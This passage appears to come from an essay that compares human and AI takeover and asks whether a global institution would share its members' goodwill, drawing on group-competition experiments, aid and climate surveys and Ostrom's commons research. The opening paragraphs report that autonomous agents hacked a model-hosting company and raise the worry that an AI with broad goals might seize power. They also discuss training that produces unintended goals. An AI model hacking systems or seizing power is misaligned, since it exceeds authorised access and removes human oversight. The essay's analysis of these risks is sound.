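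Davidson thinks some training in kindness would still have an effect, and that developers could strengthen that effect by training coding AIs in simulated companies with colleagues and customers. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* (2026) raises the related worry that a model trained only to do as its user says might take on the personality that best fits such behaviour in its training data, which could be a sociopath's. It proposes training modest prosocial habits, such as pointing out serious risks to the public, and ranking them below rules against deception. The habits are modest because an AI with the broad goal of improving the world might seize power to achieve it.

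Events since Davidson wrote give some reason for caution about how nice AI systems are. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* mentions that in the summer of 2026, autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A system can do this without malice, but the episode shows that an agent's politeness in conversation is not enough evidence of how it will act.

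Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong had also made the point about training. One, evhub, thought Davidson's view would hold if companies kept to the older methods, but probably not if they rewarded systems mainly for results. Another noted that such training often produces goals nobody intended. In one known case, a system meant to identify tumours had learned to identify rulers, presumably because doctors had placed rulers beside the tumours in the photographs.

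The same reader thought an AI takeover was much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction, since almost nobody wants extinction and most people want something from other people, even if only their fear. A third reader doubted that this would protect anyone, because AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than humans, and an uncaring dictator might replace us with them. The second reader answered that a terrible regime can change as long as some people are alive, whereas extinction is permanent. This advantage of human rule is real but smaller under decisive control, because a ruler who never ages and cannot be overthrown could prevent change for as long as he liked.

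## Would a global institution share the prosociality of its members?

One alternative to rule by one person is a global institution that answers to everyone. Even if most people wish others well, such an institution might not act accordingly, because its conduct depends on its rules as well as its members' motives. Imagine a committee of five whose weights on the welfare of poor foreigners (β) are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. They vote on an aid programme that brings the foreigners three dollars for each dollar the members pay, so by the rule given earlier, a member favours it if β is above 0.25. The average β is 0.36, but the programme loses by three votes to two. It would pass if any two members could commit the committee's money. Under a unanimity rule, one indifferent member could block it, however much the other four cared about the foreigners.

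### Groups compete more than individuals

Belonging to a group can also change how people behave. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons between individuals and groups in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and found that groups generally competed more. The difference was larger when members decided jointly and when the two sides' interests conflicted sharply.

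Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, had 398 British students play such a game once. Some played against another student. The rest heard that their group of about ten would play another group and that a majority vote would decide their group's choice. Among the individuals, 63% chose to compete, compared with 74% of the group members. The group members made their choices without discussion, so belonging to a group in name only may be enough to make people more competitive, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. Among players with more power than their opponents, 80% chose to compete, compared with 65% of those with less power.

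Group members may distrust other groups more than they distrust individuals, or feel that nobody will hold them personally responsible. They can also tell themselves that they are being greedy for their teammates' sake, so kindness may not protect against this effect. Wildschut and Insko cite research in which guilt-prone people competed less when they played for themselves, but more when they played for a group whose welfare they had in mind.

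Making people answer for their choices doesn't necessarily make them more cooperative. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) reports an experiment in which some players expected to discuss their decisions afterwards with the people on their side of the laboratory. Among these players, group members competed 50% of the time and individuals 14%. When choices stayed private, the figures were 26% and 17%, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper also cites evidence that negotiators who answer to the people they represent concede less and reach fewer agreements. Elections may therefore discourage delegates from abusing the people they represent while making them less cooperative with everyone else.

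### Letting someone else do it

Institutions also let people leave unpleasant decisions to others. John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber (2010) let players in a dictator game hire agents to divide the money for them. Recipients got much less than when players divided it themselves. The players had only picked an agent, and the agents could feel that they were only doing their job. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) found that delegation also shifts blame. When recipients could punish people for an unfair division, they mostly punished the person who chose it, not the person who had delegated the choice.

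A global institution would have long chains of delegation, from voters to governments to delegates to officials, and people at each stage could leave a harmful act to those at the next stage. But delegation can also make an institution kinder, as when a government gives aid money to doctors who care more about the patients than the average taxpayer does.

Voting dilutes responsibility in a similar way. Let p be the chance that one vote decides the outcome, c the voter's cost if a generous policy passes, B what others gain, and e the satisfaction of voting for something one approves of. A vote for the policy is then worth

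p[βB − (1 − β)c] + e

In an electorate of millions, a single vote is very unlikely to decide the result, so how people vote depends largely on what they enjoy expressing. They may therefore vote for more generosity than they would choose if the decision were theirs alone, or for more cruelty if they enjoy expressing anger.

### One defector among ten

Suppose ten countries are all paying to limit global warming. Each has a different number from 0 to 9 and pays only as long as at least that many others do. All ten keep paying at first, because each sees nine others paying. Then country 0, which used to pay whatever the others did, elects a government that cares only about money and stops paying. The remaining nine now each see eight others paying, so country 9 stops. Country 8 then sees only seven others and stops too. This continues until nobody pays, although nine of the ten governments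 never changed their attitude.

The result depends on which country defects. If country 5 had stopped paying instead, countries 9, 8, 7 and 6 would have followed, but countries 0 to 4 would have continued, because each would still have seen four others paying.

A credible sanction can prevent the collapse. Suppose paying costs country 0 a net $10 billion a year, and the others threaten tariffs that would cost it $12 billion. If country 0 is certain that defecting would bring the tariffs, it keeps paying, so do the rest, and nobody has to impose them. If it thinks the chance of tariffs is only 50%, it expects to lose $6 billion by defecting and $10 billion by paying, so it defects. The threat works only if country 0 puts the chance above 10/12, or about 83%.

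That condition is hard to meet, because tariffs also hurt the countries that impose them, and each would rather another country imposed them. Some people do accept this kind of cost, as in experiments Fehr and Charness describe, where onlookers paid to punish a player who had treated someone else unfairly. But a government that wants to do the same has to justify the cost to its own voters.

### What people say and what governments pay

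In 2021 and 2022 the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would.

Agreement was more common in the poorest fifth of countries (78%) than in the richest fifth (62%). But in the 125-country cooperation experiment, where people could give up $30 for the climate, richer countries cooperated more. People in poor, hot countries may have more reason to fear global warming, but the reversal also suggests that agreeing in a survey and giving up money measure partly different things.

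Support for redistribution between countries is also high. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, described a plan to cap the world's carbon emissions, auction permits to companies, and share the revenue equally among all adults. They told respondents that the typical person in their country would lose money. Even so, 76% of people in four European countries and 54% of Americans supported the plan.

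To check whether respondents were trying to look good, the researchers showed some of them a list of policies and others the same list with the plan added, and asked only how many policies they supported. People with the longer list supported 0.62 more policies on average, which implies that about 62% supported the plan. This was close to the 65% who said yes when asked directly, so few people seem to have lied. But people can sincerely favour a plan and still abandon it once they have to pay for it. American support fell by 11 points after people read a list with six arguments against the plan and three for it.

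Governments give much less than these answers suggest. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) reports that foreign aid from the main donor countries fell from 0.34% of their combined national income in 2024 to 0.26% in 2025, the largest yearly drop on record. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7%. Donor countries spent about 13% of the money on refugees at home.

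If the 62% of people in the richest countries who said they would give 1% of their income did so, and they earned about as much as everyone else, they would raise about 0.6% of all household income. That is more than twice the share of national income that donor governments spend on aid. The comparison is rough because governments also fight climate change at home, and much aid has nothing to do with the climate.

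### Why is the gap so wide?

Part of the gap probably comes from hypothetical answers. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes a study by Kevin Tiede and colleagues in which 37% of participants said they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF. When they then got the chance, 4% did. Tiede points out that more people might have given with more time or a choice of charity. People may also prefer a tax that everyone pays to a donation that others can avoid, so the 4% is a poor estimate of how many would accept such a tax.

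Mistaken beliefs could also hold people back. In the Gallup data, for each extra percentage point of compatriots they expected to contribute, people were 0.46 points more likely to say they would contribute themselves. If that link were causal, raising the average estimate from 43% to the true 69% would raise willingness by about 12 points. But people who already want to contribute may assume that others are like them, and the experiments are discouraging. When Tiede's team told some participants that 68% of people were willing to donate, more of them said they were willing too, but actual donations did not clearly change. Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues, in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, showed Germans accurate poll results. Two weeks later, these people still gave higher estimates of public support than those who had not seen the results,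 but their own attitudes and intentions had barely changed.

The misjudgement may not be specific to climate. The University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* explains that people's estimates of extreme proportions tend to be too close to the middle, so they underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities. Participants in Tiede's study guessed that 23% of the others had donated, nearly six times the true figure.

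Mistakes by policymakers could matter more. *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute* (Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti, 2025) found that 191 people at the 2024 assembly guessed, on average, that 37% of the world's population would give 1% of their income. They underestimated how many people say they would give, but if Tiede's results are any guide, they may have overestimated how many actually would.

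Political institutions best explain the sudden fall in aid, because whoever controls a budget can change it much faster than people's values change. The United States cut its aid by 57% in one year, which accounts for three-quarters of the total drop, and Americans' concern for foreigners is very unlikely to have fallen nearly as much.

Voters also give governments little reason to make aid a priority. When Fabre and colleagues had people choose between political platforms, promises of better public services, such as healthcare, housing and education, attracted the most support. About 62% of respondents wanted their country to give more aid, but only 17% wanted this unconditionally. Among those who set conditions, 73% wanted to be sure that the money would reach people in need, and 48% wanted other rich countries to give more too. So roughly a fifth of all respondents were conditional cooperators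 on behalf of their country, and no national government can meet their condition alone.

### When nobody can leave

A global institution could meet that condition by making every country pay. *Public international redistribution in high-income countries* (2025) reports that large surveys show support for a democratic world government to deal with global issues. Fabre and colleagues cite surveys from Brazil, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in which between 55% and 74% of people favoured one.

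Such an institution would also give people in poor countries a vote on how much rich countries pay. They currently can't vote for the governments that decide aid budgets. If the institution had no outside rival, it would have no excuse to starve its people to pay for an army.

But competition could continue inside a global institution. Delegates to a world parliament, for example, would still belong to nations, parties and religions. Winquist and Larson (2004), in *Source of the discontinuity effect*, found that people compete more when they play against a group and when they are in one, with stronger evidence for the second effect. *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization* notes that punishment, leadership and the rule of law usually protect members of a group from each other but work less well on outsiders. People therefore have a reason to be wary of cooperating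 with other groups, so groups may merge less readily than individuals join together.

If people couldn't leave, the institution would also have less reason to treat them well. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people can respond to a failing organisation by leaving or by complaining, and that complaints carry more weight when the people complaining could leave. Roughly three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop people leaving. Under a world government, people would have no other country to move to. They would also have no other country to compare their own with, so it would be harder for them to tell whether a policy was failing.

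### What a large assembly overlooks

A large assembly is much safer than one ruler if the main danger is rare malevolence. If 1% of people are malevolent, a ruler picked at random has a 1% chance of being malevolent. If an assembly of 101 people is picked at random and decides by majority, the chance that malevolent people control it is less than one in 10⁷⁰. Real assemblies aren't random samples, and a malevolent leader may persuade or frighten the others, but the assembly would still be safer even if malevolent people were much more likely than others to be selected.

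The same arithmetic works against concerns that only a minority shares. Fabre and colleagues asked people which group they defend when they vote, and 20% chose all sentient beings, including animals. A ruler picked at random from these respondents would have a one in five chance of giving that answer, but the chance that a majority of a random assembly of 101 would give it is less than one in a billion. People who vote for their own country may still oppose cruelty to animals. But animals, like future people, cannot vote, and an assembly in which few members make animals a priority could neglect them until public opinion changes.

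Averaging the weights people put on others' welfare would give a minority's concerns more influence than majority voting does. If a fifth of people put a weight of 0.1 on animals' welfare and the rest put none, the average is 0.02. An institution that acted on this average would help animals whenever they gained more than 49 units for each unit that people gave up, while a majority vote could still reject such help. But averaging would also count hostility, so a few people with strongly negative weights could cancel out the goodwill of many.

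### Commons that lasted

Some communities have managed shared resources for centuries without a ruler or a market. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared many of them, including users of Swiss alpine pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation systems, with several that failed. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 said that nobody could send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed over the winter. Compliance was easy to check, and the official who fined offenders had a reason to look for them because he kept half of each fine.

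Ostrom found that long-lasting commons had clear boundaries around the resource and the people entitled to use it. Their rules suited local conditions, and most of those affected could help change them. Users monitored each other or employed monitors who answered to them. Penalties started small and rose with repeated or serious offences, and people could settle disputes cheaply. Higher authorities left users free to organise, and larger systems were made up of nested smaller ones. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found good support for these principles. But communities that are already cooperative may also find it easier to adopt them.

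The rules address the weakness in the ten-country example. Monitoring lets conditional cooperators see whether others are still contributing, and a small early penalty can get a defector to contribute again before anyone else stops.

They are harder to apply to the whole world. Villagers can count cows, but a country can hide some of its emissions or a weapons programme. Ostrom and colleagues pointed out in 1999 that global agreements usually need every government's consent, which lets any one of them hold out for better terms. They added that we have only one planet to experiment on, whereas a village that chooses bad rules can copy its neighbours or move. Successful commons have also often depended on keeping people out. In 1483 Törbel barred outsiders who bought land there from using the common pasture, an option a world institution wouldn't have.

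For climate change, Ostrom favoured many overlapping authorities, from cities to international bodies, over a single global one. They could try different rules and learn from each other. People treated badly by one authority could turn to another, but the system would also allow some governments to refuse to contribute.
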